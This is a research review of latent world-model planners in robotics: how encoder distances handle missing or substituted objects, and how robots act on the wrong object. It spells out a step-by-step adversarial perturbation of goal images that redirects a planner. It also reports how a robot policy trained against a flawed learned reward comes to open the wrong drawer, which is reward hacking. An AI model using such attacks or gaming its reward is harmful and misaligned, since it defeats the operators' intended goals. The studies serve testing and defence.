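Jia and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.94 on real Meta-World outcomes, whereas a cost that also used DINOv2 features and the same kind of patch distance completed no object episodes. The two experiments used different goals and definitions of success, so these results do not necessarily conflict.

Jia and colleagues placed each goal 30 steps away, within reach of a single plan. When they used the standard test, with goals 100 steps away, the planner succeeded in 12 of 56 episodes. In smaller development runs at that distance, it never succeeded at four object tasks, including turning on a tap and pushing. Their results for distant goals are fairly close to those of Sakib and colleagues.

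Success in the AUROC test also required the hand to be in the right place. With DINO-WM, the object reached its goal in 80 of the 112 tasks, but only 45 tasks were full successes, so 35 of the 67 failures were due to the hand alone. A cost that is highly sensitive to the hand should detect those failures easily. Besides the image, the cost included a small term for the robot's own measurement of its hand position. When Jia and colleagues compared successes and failures that differed only in the hand, the real cost ranked 99% of the pairs correctly.

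The two results are compatible. The exchange rate concerns the choice between an outcome with the object wrong and one with the hand wrong, which this test seldom isolates. The AUROC counts both outcomes as failures, so it doesn't show which one the planner would choose.

A high AUROC can also coexist with poor choices among similar outcomes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, executed 64 action sequences from the last round of each search and ranked the real outcomes by latent distance. They scored the top-ranked sequence on a scale where 0 means it was always the best one and 1 means it was no better than a random choice. JEPA-WM scored 0.06 on a maze task, 0.53 on Push-T and 0.83 on the Meta-World task of reaching past a wall. A neglected object can't explain the Meta-World score, because only the arm matters in that task. None of the planner's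 sequences reached the target there, so the ranking was among similar failures.

### What changes when the goal is infeasible

When the goal is feasible, the outcome with both the hand and the object in place has the lowest distance, however heavily the distance weights hand errors relative to object errors. When the goal is infeasible, that outcome may be unreachable, and the planner may have to leave either the hand or the object out of place.

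Suppose a goal image shows an open drawer with the arm at rest, but the drawer now slides shut unless the robot holds it. The robot can either hold the drawer open with its arm out of place, or rest its arm and let the drawer close. If the misplaced arm adds more to the distance from the goal image than the closed drawer does, a robot that minimizes this distance will return to its photographed pose without doing the task.

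When the red mug is missing, by contrast, the robot can put the blue mug on the coaster and then return its arm to the pose in the photograph, so the arm adds nothing to the final distance and the earlier condition for substitution is unchanged. But the arm is away from that pose while the robot carries the blue mug. If this adds 20 to the distance, the total rises from 11 to 31, and a planner with a short horizon is even more likely to stay still. If the arm starts out of place, the planner may return it to the photographed pose and stop there. Weighting the arm's pose heavily can therefore make the robot less likely to substitute the blue mug and more likely to leave the coaster empty.

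If the goal image shows the hand holding the red mug over the coaster, moving the empty gripper there may remove most of the distance between the current image and the goal image. Targets from a demonstration could have a similar effect. The robot succeeded with them in 65 of 72 episodes because matching the recorded arm also moved the object. With no mug on the table, it might repeat the whole movement with nothing in its hand. A cost function that masks out the robot would remove this incentive to match the arm's pose.

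We can't predict substitution directly from the measured exchange rates, because Sakib and colleagues only moved the correct object slightly off target. They didn't remove or replace it, so they measured neither the absence cost nor the identity cost. A missing mug might well add more to the cost than one a few centimetres out of place, which would make the arm's relative weight smaller.

### Rearranging the rest of the scene

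Other large objects can draw a planner's effort as the arm does. Suppose the goal photograph shows a red mug and a chopping board, but the mug is now missing and somebody has moved the board to another part of the table. Each mismatched patch again adds 1, and the mug covers 4 patches and the board 20. The board causes 40 mismatches, 20 where it used to be and 20 where it is now.

| Final scene | Distance from the board | Distance at the coaster | Total |
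|---|---|---|---|
| Everything left alone | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Blue mug on the coaster, board left alone | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Board moved back, coaster empty | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Board moved back, blue mug on the coaster | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The blue mug comes from outside the frame, so taking it leaves no gap in the picture. If the robot has time for only one change, it minimizes distance by moving the board. That removes 91% of the distance, but the person who wanted the red mug gets nothing. With time for both changes, the robot would minimize distance by moving the board and substituting the blue mug for the red one.

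The goal image doesn't show which positions mattered. Moving the board back could be useful if the person wanted the whole table reset, or a nuisance if somebody had moved it to slice bread.

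## Which encoders tell one object from another

When the red mug is missing, the encoder determines both the identity cost of the blue mug and the absence cost of the empty coaster. No study seems to have measured either cost for a latent planner. Most of the evidence below comes from image retrieval, in which a program finds the stored photograph whose embedding is closest to a query photograph's. These programs usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If all embeddings have the same length, cosine similarity ranks images in the same order as squared distance.

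An encoder can confuse two objects because the difference between them is missing from the embeddings, in which case no trained readout could recover it. The difference may also be present but add little to the distance between the embeddings. Or it may be clear in the embeddings of separate patches but shrink when the encoder merges them into one vector for the whole image.

### Raw pixels and reconstruction

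Raw-pixel distance depends only on which colour is at which position. Suppose, with invented values for red, green and blue on the usual scale of 0 to 255, that the red mug is (200, 30, 30), the blue mug (30, 30, 200) and the wooden coaster (150, 110, 70). At each pixel where the goal image shows the red mug, the blue mug adds

(200 − 30)² + (30 − 30)² + (30 − 200)² = 57,800

and the bare coaster adds

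(200 − 150)² + (30 − 110)² + (30 − 70)² = 10,500

The penalty for the wrong object is more than five times the penalty for a missing one, so the planner does better leaving the coaster empty. A red bowl or a folded red napkin would add almost no penalty where it overlapped the mug's outline.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches from the visible ones. This training rewards the encoder for keeping whatever helps fill the gaps, such as colour, texture and position, but not for placing two photographs of the same object close together. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested whether five encoders, including an MAE and DINOv2, preserve colour. A readout trained on some of the 708 object classes had to name the colour of classes it had not seen. Its accuracy dropped when the researchers removed the visible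 colour from the images, although the class of the object remained decodable. The embeddings therefore contain visible colour, but a readout can't show how much colour adds to the distance between them.

### What training rewards in DINOv2 and CLIP

*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) works out which differences between images the training of CLIP and DINOv2 controls. For CLIP, the gradient of the training loss with respect to an image embedding z is

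∂L/∂z = Σⱼ wⱼ tⱼ

where the tⱼ are caption embeddings and the wⱼ are weights. Training therefore pushes the image embedding only along directions that captions span. For DINOv2 the gradient is Wᵀ(p − q), where p and q are the outputs of the two copies of the network and W is a matrix applied to the embedding. Here the push stays within the directions that W picks out. In both cases, training only weakly constrains any difference outside those directions, so the encoder may keep it or lose it.

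CLIP learns to match images with captions, which often name an object and sometimes its colour but rarely mention details such as a chip in a mug's handle. Its training therefore does little to separate two red mugs. DINOv2 learns to match pairs of views that usually show the same individual object, so its training is more likely to preserve small markings.

A well-known test from 2024 uses "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images that CLIP embeds almost identically but DINOv2 embeds differently. Later image-text encoders have narrowed the gap with DINOv2. SigLIP 2, which is trained with self-supervision as well as image-caption matching, comes close to DINOv2 in the statue test described below.

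### Colour, shape and texture

CLIP responds strongly to colours that captions name. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested a version of CLIP on a dataset of 37 fruit classes, then on web images of the same classes in nine colours, found with phrases such as "purple lemon". Accuracy fell from 81% to 51%, and a yellow eggplant shifted toward lemon. The paper attributes the whole drop to colour, although pictures of purple lemons may well be unusual in other ways too. If colour affects latent distance in the same way, a planner using CLIP might choose a red bowl over a blue mug when the red mug in the goal image is missing.

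Encoders also differ in how sensitive they are to small differences in colour. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 50 encoders on plain patches of slightly different colours and mapped how quickly similarity fell as the colour moved away from a reference. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, gave smooth, spread-out maps in which small differences had little effect, while DINOv2's maps were sharper.

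Their numerical score is harder to interpret. For each reference colour they sampled 500 others, half of them from the region that people can't tell from the reference. They then compared this half with the 250 colours the encoder placed nearest the reference, dividing the number of colours in both sets by the number in either set. The best encoder scored about 0.22, but picking 250 of the 500 colours at random would score about 0.33 (125 shared colours out of 375). Either every encoder did worse than chance or the calculation differs from the description, so the maps are better evidence than the score.

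The usual test for shape and texture used to be a set of images that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a keyboard with an elephant's skin. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often couldn't recognise the textures in these images. Their agreement on texture was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement on texture was 0.80 for a new set of 6,000 source images, processed to give separate shape and texture cues.

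The choice of test changes the conclusion. An ordinary image classifier, ResNet-50, had a texture preference of 0.77 in the old test and 0.49 in the new one, where 0.5 is neutral. All the versions of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 in the new test preferred shape, whereas the old test found no significant preference in two of the three OpenCLIP models. However, Kim and colleagues got these results by training a linear classifier on the embeddings, which doesn't establish that shape outweighs texture in the raw distance. If shape does outweigh texture there, another mug is a more likely substitute for a mug than a differently shaped object with the same glaze.

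### Picking one statue out of 306

Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, tested whether encoders can tell individual statues apart, using 1,691 photographs of 306 small bronze dwarves in Wrocław, Poland. Many of the statues belong to themed series in the same style, so colour and material do little to distinguish them. For each photograph, the encoder was right if the nearest of all the other photographs showed the same statue.

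Kargın also ran two harder versions. One left out all photographs by the query's photographer. The other left out all photographs of the query's statue, so every possible answer was wrong. The program then accepted the nearest photograph as a match only if its similarity to the query reached a threshold, which Kargın set so that the program would accept 90% of queries whose statue was present.

| Encoder | Right statue first | Right statue first, photographer left out | Wrong statue accepted when the right one was absent |
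|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 94.4% | 85.2% | 21.6% |
| DINOv2 | 93.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 91.2% | 75.0% | 43.8% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 54.1% | 67.4% |

The last column is the closest retrieval comes to an infeasible goal, because the right object is missing and the nearest match must be something else. With CLIP, two thirds of these wrong matches were similar enough to pass. The wrong statues stood in their own surroundings, but a robot could put the wrong mug exactly where the goal image shows the right one.

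Leaving out the photographer's pictures also removes many correct photographs, which explains most of DINOv2's drop. Kargın compared this with removing the same number at random and attributed 2.6 percentage points of DINOv2's drop to the photographer, compared with 13.2 points of CLIP's. CLIP's similarity therefore depends more on how and where the picture was taken. Those circumstances stay the same when a robot views a substitute through the camera that took the goal photograph.

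*DINOv3* (2025) reports a similar ordering for artworks in New York's Metropolitan Museum. DINOv3 scored 10.8 points higher than DINOv2 at finding the exact work, and most image-text encoders scored far lower.

Encoders that learn to fill in hidden parts of an image did much worse with the statues. MAE found the right statue 46.8% of the time and I-JEPA 55.6%. I-JEPA predicts the embeddings of hidden regions instead of their pixels. Kargın averaged the patch embeddings for both, so the scores may reflect the averaging as much as the training. Another masked encoder, EVA-02, learned to predict CLIP's features and reached 84.5%, so masking alone can't explain the low scores.

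I-JEPA is the nearest relative of V-JEPA 2 in the test, which did not include V-JEPA 2 itself. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting hidden parts of a video, which should lead it to encode where things are and how they move. It may also encode an object's appearance, since the object usually looks the same a moment later, but that is a guess. Terver and colleagues tried V-JEPA 2 inside latent planners, along with several versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3. A small DINOv2 worked best for simulated navigation, and a large DINOv3 worked best for handling objects with a real robot. These results measure success at feasible tasks, not the ability to tell objects apart.

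### The right object elsewhere or a look-alike in its place

Only 13.8% of DINOv2's mistakes on statues were confusions within a group of similar statues. In some of the others, the statue was tiny and the background filled the frame.

*NearID* (Cvejic, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much the background affects an encoder's similarity scores. The test used pictures of 500 objects, each shown against two or three backgrounds. Image generators replaced each object with a similar one and left the background unchanged. An encoder passed the test for an object only if it always scored two pictures of that object on different backgrounds as more similar than the object and its replacement on the same background. The researchers then repeated the test with the backgrounds removed.

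| Encoder | Passed with whole images | Passed with backgrounds removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 10.3% | 51.3% |
| DINOv2 | 20.4% | 63.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | 30.7% | 64.7% |
| SigLIP 2 with a trained readout | 99.2% | 95.3% |

In most cases, changing the object moved the embedding less than changing the background did. This suggests that substituting a different object often adds little distance compared with other differences in a scene. But Cvejic and colleagues didn't test a picture with the object removed, so it remains unknown how much distance a missing object adds. The background of a robot's workspace also usually stays the same, so if the right mug is available, putting it in place still gives a distance near zero.

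The last row shows that SigLIP 2's patch embeddings contain the information needed to identify the object. Cvejic and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained a small readout network to combine these embeddings. Its training examples included the same object on different backgrounds and look-alikes on the same background. Smaller differences were harder to recover. When only part of an object changed, such as the toe-cap of a boot, the trained readout scored 35% and all three plain encoders scored 0%. A simpler readout may add very little. In the statue test, a linear readout on the whole-image vector raised CLIP's accuracy by 3.1 points and did not raise DINOv2's.

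Training a distance to reject look-alikes can make it worse at other judgments. One version of the readout, trained with look-alikes as extra wrong answers, passed for 99.6% of objects, but its correlation with people's ratings of how well generated images preserved an object was only 0.25, compared with 0.52 for plain SigLIP 2. A planner using such a distance might avoid the blue mug but be worse at ranking partial successes.

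Matching human judgements of similarity doesn't solve the problem either. DreamSim, an image-similarity measure from 2023, was trained on people's judgements of which pictures looked more alike. People may judge two kitchens alike without checking whether the mug on the table is the same. Cvejic and colleagues point out that DreamSim compares whole scenes, including layout and pose, so a similar object against the right background can still score well.

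### One vector or one for each patch

Merging the patches into one vector makes small objects count for less. Suppose an object covers m of an image's N patches, and replacing it shifts the embedding of each of those patches by the same vector d. If the planner compares patches separately, the replacement adds

(m/N) ‖d‖²

to the cost. If it averages the patches first and then compares the averages, the replacement adds only

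(m/N)² ‖d‖²

If a mug covers 4 patches, an arm covers 40, and every patch shifts by the same amount, the mug counts for a tenth as much as the arm in the first case and a hundredth as much in the second. This would add to the bias toward matching the arm. It doesn't make a wrong mug more acceptable than an empty coaster, because averaging shrinks the penalties for both by the same factor.

A plain average of patch embeddings can even remove the reason to substitute one object for another. If the embeddings carried no information about position, moving the blue mug from the kettle to the coaster would not change the average. This calculation is only a guide, because real patch embeddings do encode position and many encoders produce a learned summary instead of an average.

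In *Beyond Resolution*, Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026) demonstrated dilution in the encoder DINOv3. They pasted the same cut-out of an object onto larger and larger grey canvases, without resizing it. When the object filled only 1/36 of the image, the whole-image vector had a similarity of 0.77 to the vector for the tightly cropped object.

A second experiment tested whether twelve encoders could match 3,021 objects rendered from five distances. For nine encoders, differences in how much of the frame the object filled caused more than 80% of the failures, and lost detail caused the rest. Lost detail mattered more for CLIP and SigLIP 2, where it accounted for 41% and 56% of failures. A robot with a fixed camera mostly avoids differences in size within the frame, because the mug fills the same share of the goal image and the final image. But the canvas test shows that even a plain grey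 border can change a whole-image vector considerably.

Comparing smaller regions does not reliably solve the problem. According to Meivar and colleagues, *Patch-wise Retrieval* (2025) found that matching regions helps most with small and off-centre objects. Kargın tried a simple grid of regions on the statues and saw no improvement when the photographer was left out. Planners such as DINO-WM also compare each patch only with the one at the same position, whereas region-matching programs can search the whole picture for the object.

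### An encoder that has seen only one task

LeWorldModel's encoder learns from recordings of a single task. In Push-T, the recordings always show the same grey block and blue pusher, so training never requires the encoder to tell one block from another. Researchers have measured how the embedding responds to position, but no published test has replaced the block with a different object.

Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, compared latent distances with real differences in the positions and angles of things in the scene. On Push-T, the rank correlation between the two was 0.13 for LeWM and 0.70 for DINO-WM. They define an embedding direction's metric leverage as its average contribution to the squared distance between the embeddings of two random images. This equals 2λ, where λ is the variance of the embeddings along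 that direction, so a property that causes little variation in the embeddings contributes little to the distance.

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, found that the correlation is low because the embedding distance levels off as the block moves farther out of place. They took 4,000 Push-T scenes and moved one object at a time. Moving the block by one pixel shifted the embedding by 0.82 on average, compared with 0.28 for the pusher. But with the block 32 pixels out of place, the distance had reached 88% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes. The correlation was 0.41 among the closest 5% of scene pairs and 0.11 among the rest.

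Sakib and colleagues attributed LeWM's failures on distant Push-T goals to the pusher dominating the embedding. This complicates their explanation, because pixel for pixel the block counts about three times as much as the pusher. The levelling off may partly explain the failures, since once the block is far from its goal, moving it somewhat closer barely changes the embedding distance.

When Bhosikar and colleagues redrew goal images for Reacher, the task with a jointed arm, their software accidentally shifted the floor's checkerboard pattern slightly. This changed the embedding by 223 units of squared distance, more than the 193 units from moving the arm by 23 degrees. Using the redrawn images as goals cut the success rate from 56% to 27%, although the arm was in exactly the same pose.

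The shifted floor pattern can change which outcome is closest to the goal, even though the robot can't change the floor. Separate changes interact in a single vector, as the wrong colour and the vacated place did for the blue mug, so the floor can add more distance to one outcome than to another. The new tablecloth in the earlier example left the ranking of outcomes alone, but with this kind of encoder it may affect the ranking as much as the wrong mug.

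### A goal image that looks unchanged

The shifted floor was at least visible. Bhosikar and colleagues also redirected LeWM's planner with changes to the goal image that people can't see. Their attack on Push-T works as follows:

1. Draw a fake goal scene in which the block is about 17 pixels from its true goal position, and compute its embedding.
2. Adjust the pixels of the real goal image, using the encoder's published weights, until its embedding is as close as possible to the fake one. No pixel value may change by more than 4 on the scale of 0 to 255.
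3. Give the altered goal image to the planner and leave everything else as it was.

With the invisible change, success fell from 87% to 32% over 300 trials. Random noise twice as large left success at 88%. Giving the planner the fake goal scene itself produced 18% success, so the invisible change caused most of the drop that an openly wrong goal did. When the limit was 8 instead of 4, the block finished closer to the fake position than to the true one in 65% of trials.

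With the original limit of 4, the attack cut success from 86% to 38% in Two-Room and from 61% to 30% on Reacher. The drop on Cube was smaller, from 70% to 54%. The cube started close enough to its goal position in 73% of trials, which left less for a false goal to disrupt. LeWM's built-in check, which compares each predicted embedding with the next camera image, can't detect this attack because the model never predicts the goal image.

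Two images can therefore have similar embeddings even though they look different to a person, or different embeddings even though they look the same. The altered image looks the same as the original to a person, but its embedding is close to that of a scene with the block visibly elsewhere. Ordinary camera noise is unlikely to have this effect, since the attack depends on choosing each pixel with knowledge of the encoder. The attack changed where the block appeared to be, not which object it appeared to be, and nobody has shown that a similar change would make LeWM treat a tea tin as a mug.

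### Likely substitutes

Every entry in the middle column below is an inference about a case where the goal image shows a red mug and the mug is missing.

| Encoder type | Likely substitute (inferred) | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Anything of the same red that fills the same outline | Strong for colour and position, which follow from the formula |
| Reconstruction (MAE) | An object of similar colour and size in the same place | Weak: a colour readout, and a statue test that used averaged patches |
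| Self-supervised (DINOv2, DINOv3) | A near-duplicate, such as another red mug of the same model | Moderate: direct tests of exact-object retrieval, and look-alike swaps for DINOv2 |
| Image-text (CLIP) | Any red mug, or possibly another red object | Moderate for similar mugs, weak for other red objects |
| Image-text with self-supervision (SigLIP 2) | A similar red mug, especially against the original background | Moderate: the same retrieval and swap tests |
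| Video prediction (V-JEPA 2) | Perhaps an object of similar shape and size | Very weak: no identity test, only results for its relative I-JEPA |
| Trained with the world model (LeWM) | Unpredictable for objects absent from the training recordings | Weak for identity; strong that its distance can disagree with human judgement |

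## Evidence that robots act on the wrong object

Researchers have counted how often robots act on the wrong object, but not for robots that use latent planners. The most careful counts come from robots trained with a learned visual reward, a model that uses camera images to score how well an attempt followed a written instruction. Other experiments use robots that learned by imitating demonstrations. In most of these tests the requested object was available, so the robot could have followed the instruction.

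### Training a robot to open the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet when the drawer above it was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It was a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer ended less than 54 mm open and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. The simulator supplied these measurements, which the reward model never saw.

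The arm ran a diffusion policy, a neural network that starts with random numbers and gradually refines them into a short sequence of movements. The policy first learned from demonstrations, and Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning. Each training run included 5,040 practice attempts, and a reward model called Robometer scored each attempt when it ended.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built that model from a general vision-language model and more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot. It learned to estimate how far a task has progressed, to judge whether it has succeeded, and to pick the better of two attempts. Some training examples paired a video with the instruction for a different task, and the correct progress score for these was zero. These examples gave Robometer practice at rejecting the wrong task, but probably little practice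 at telling one drawer from another in the same cabinet, because two tasks drawn from such a large collection usually look quite different.

Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
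| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Task completion measured by the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last row is the control, which used the same starting policy and training method but a reward that was correct by definition. Its small rise in wrong-object failures could be chance. Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the control, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 13.0. Three further training runs with each reward gave a similar result. Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the extra failures.

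RoboReward-8B is a separate model that scores attempts from 1 to 5. Liang and colleagues had already reported that it gave high scores to wrong-object attempts and that these scores reinforced the mistake during training. Luo and colleagues found the same weakness in Robometer. Its published recipe ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, this rule ended 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the successes.

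The effect was smaller when training started from a second policy, which had already been trained with both reward models. Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over five training runs, 302 attempts that had failed in some other way became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Most of the new wrong-object failures had already been failures, so they did not lower the success rate.

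The policies behaved similarly on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the control policies in 10.0%, and the Robometer policies in 24.2%. The difference between the Robometer and control policies is 14.2 points, with an interval from 4.2 to 25.0. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer, but that rise could be due to chance.

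### Why both outcomes grow

Two common checks would have missed the problem. Success rose during training, and Robometer separated successes from failures well, with an AUROC of 0.85. But 352 of the starting policy's 424 failures were attempts that opened neither drawer far enough to count. Robometer told successes from these with an AUROC of 0.914, and from the 72 wrong-object failures with an AUROC of only 0.539, barely better than chance. The overall figure is the weighted average:

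(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

Training shifts a policy toward whatever scores well compared with its other attempts. Luo and colleagues describe this with a standard result for reinforcement learning that penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under that penalty is

π_β(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^{r(τ)/β}

Here τ is an attempt, π₀(τ) is how often the starting policy produces it, r(τ) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the frequency of each attempt by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the frequencies so they add up to 1.

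To get the share of a whole outcome c, such as wrong-object failures, add up all the attempts with that outcome. If p₀(c) is its share before training, its share afterwards is

p_β(c) = p₀(c) × (average of e^{r/β} within c) / (average of e^{r/β} over all attempts)

When the penalty is strong, r/β is small and e^{r/β} is close to 1 + r/β. The formula then reduces to

p_β(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β]

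where r̄_c is the outcome's mean reward and r̄ is the mean over all attempts. An outcome becomes more frequent if its mean reward is above the overall mean. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes a mean reward of .64 and wrong-object failures .61. The mean over all attempts was .32, so the other failures must have averaged about .18. The table applies the first formula with 1/β = 2, a value chosen for illustration, and uses the mean reward for each outcome as the reward for every attempt with that outcome.

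| Outcome | Share before | Mean reward | Compared with the overall mean | Weight (e^{2r}) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | .64 | +.32 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | .61 | +.29 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | .18 | −.14 | 1.43 | 47% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common as other failures become rarer, although Robometer scores successes slightly higher than wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues repeated the calculation with the actual score of each attempt and chose β to match the rise in reward during training. They predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula can only reweight behaviour the starting policy already showed, so it misses anything new the robot learns, which may explain why wrong-object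 failures rose more than predicted.

With a weak penalty, the highest scores dominate. In the study with the second starting policy, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also tried a restricted form of training that only chose which of 24 fixed sets of random numbers the policy started from. In one such run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that would at least alert anyone watching the success rate.

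Robometer evidently detects that a robot has opened a drawer, but its scores depend little on which drawer the instruction names, which explains the high score for the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with different instructions. When the instruction named the top drawer, Robometer still gave a higher mean score to attempts that had opened the middle drawer (.75) than to those that had opened the top one (.60). When the instruction named a cup, all the scores fell almost to zero.

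### Predicting which cube the robot would stack

In a second task, the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or a slightly different red. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so swapping the cubes' positions usually changed which one it stacked.

When the policy favours one position, it stacks whichever cube is there, so wrong-object stacks take the place of correct ones, whereas on the drawer task a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the reward for stacking the decoy with the reward for stacking the target, and predicted the result for three arrangements before training.

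Robometer gave wrong stacks a higher mean score than correct ones (.67 versus .55) when the target was in the first position and the near-red decoy was in the second. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would become more common, and their share of attempts rose from 20% to 69%. Training with a correct reward eliminated wrong stacks.

After the two cubes were swapped, Robometer gave correct stacks an average score of .73 and wrong ones .52. The share of wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero, as predicted. Robometer scored stacks higher when the red cube came from the second position, regardless of which red cube it was. This bias favored wrong stacks in the original arrangement and correct ones after the swap.

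The third arrangement put the target back in the first position but mixed near-red and blue decoys during training. Robometer rated the target far above the blue decoy. Because the policy chose the same position for both decoy colours, Luo and colleagues predicted that it would settle on the target's position. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

### A check before training and a repair

The formula needs only attempts by the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check to run before training:

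1. Run the starting policy on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. A simulator can do this, or a person can watch the videos.
3. Score each attempt with the reward model.
4. Raise a warning if wrong-object failures have a higher mean reward than the attempts they compete with.

The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was right in all nine comparisons, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. But the comparisons cover only two tasks, and eight of them used Robometer in some form.

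The last step also requires knowing which options the policy is choosing between. In the swapped cube arrangement, wrong stacks averaged .52, compared with .34 for all attempts. The rule that worked for the drawer would have raised a false alarm there. Avoiding it required first noticing that the policy was choosing by position.

The repair removes the reward for moving an object that the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt, a program recreates the scene at each of the eight moments used for Robometer's input. It puts every unnamed object back where it started, leaves the robot and the named objects as they were, and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images with the original instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name it, the new images show the arm making the pulling motion while the drawer stays closed.

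On the drawer task, the repair cut the mean reward for wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27, while the mean for successes stayed at .61. Training with the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, nearly the same as the control. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong stacks to 69%, the repair eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the Franka arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

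Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, cut successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 of 512. The rule failed because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also moved another drawer that far.

### Reaching for where the object used to be

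A robot can also pick up the wrong object without having any reward or preference for it. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, and most learn by imitating demonstrations. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks whose test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed a task that instructed a robot arm to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm still reached for the dressing's usual place and grasped empty air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. It also carried out the original task when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

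In the first two cases the instruction was impossible to follow, so they are unusually similar to an infeasible goal image. But they are individual examples, and *LIBERO-PRO* does not report how often each happened. Its success rates come from scenes where the object was still present but had been moved. In those scenes, the success rates of two widely used models, OpenVLA and π₀, fell from above 90% to zero. A newer model, π₀.₅, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks.

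The empty-air case suggests a simpler explanation for the apparent substitution of soup for salad dressing, which is that the model has learned where the dressing usually stands and sends the arm there. The gripper then picks up whatever is in that place. This memorized-location explanation doesn't require the model to compare the soup with the salad dressing, or the final scene with any picture of the goal.

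In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another one in the scene, left the instruction unchanged, and recorded where the gripper first closed. The requested object was still visible elsewhere on the table. Five of six models closed the gripper at the object's training location in 796 of 800 episodes, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π₀.₅, went to the training location in 121 of 200 episodes and to the moved object in 42.

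This test doesn't show whether the scene or the instruction made the arm go there, because both pointed to the same location. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. Three of the models nearly always went to the location for the scene's original task. The other three, π₀, π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, mostly went to where the requested object had been in its own demonstrations, even though another object was now there.

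π₀.₅ could at least partly locate the moved object. The part of the network that processed the object's name gave 6.4 times as much weight to the moved object as to an average part of the image. Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction could affect movement. Excluding ambiguous cases, correct reaches fell from 29 to 0 of 200 when they blocked the route through the image, and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route from words to movements. The direct route was pulling the arm back to the old location. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct route raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% on the full set of ten tasks.

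In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found a possible mechanism for acting on the wrong object. They recorded a model's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the model was doing another task in a different scene. With π₀.₅, the arm then followed the path of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. The rate was much lower for some other models, including SmolVLA at 52.1%.

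They repeated this on a real arm after moving the original object 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials the arm went to the recorded position, where it picked up the wrong block if there was one and closed its gripper on nothing if there wasn't. The inserted activity therefore encodes a place more than an object. Because the experimenters inserted that activity themselves, the 50 trials don't show how often an unmodified robot would make the same mistake.

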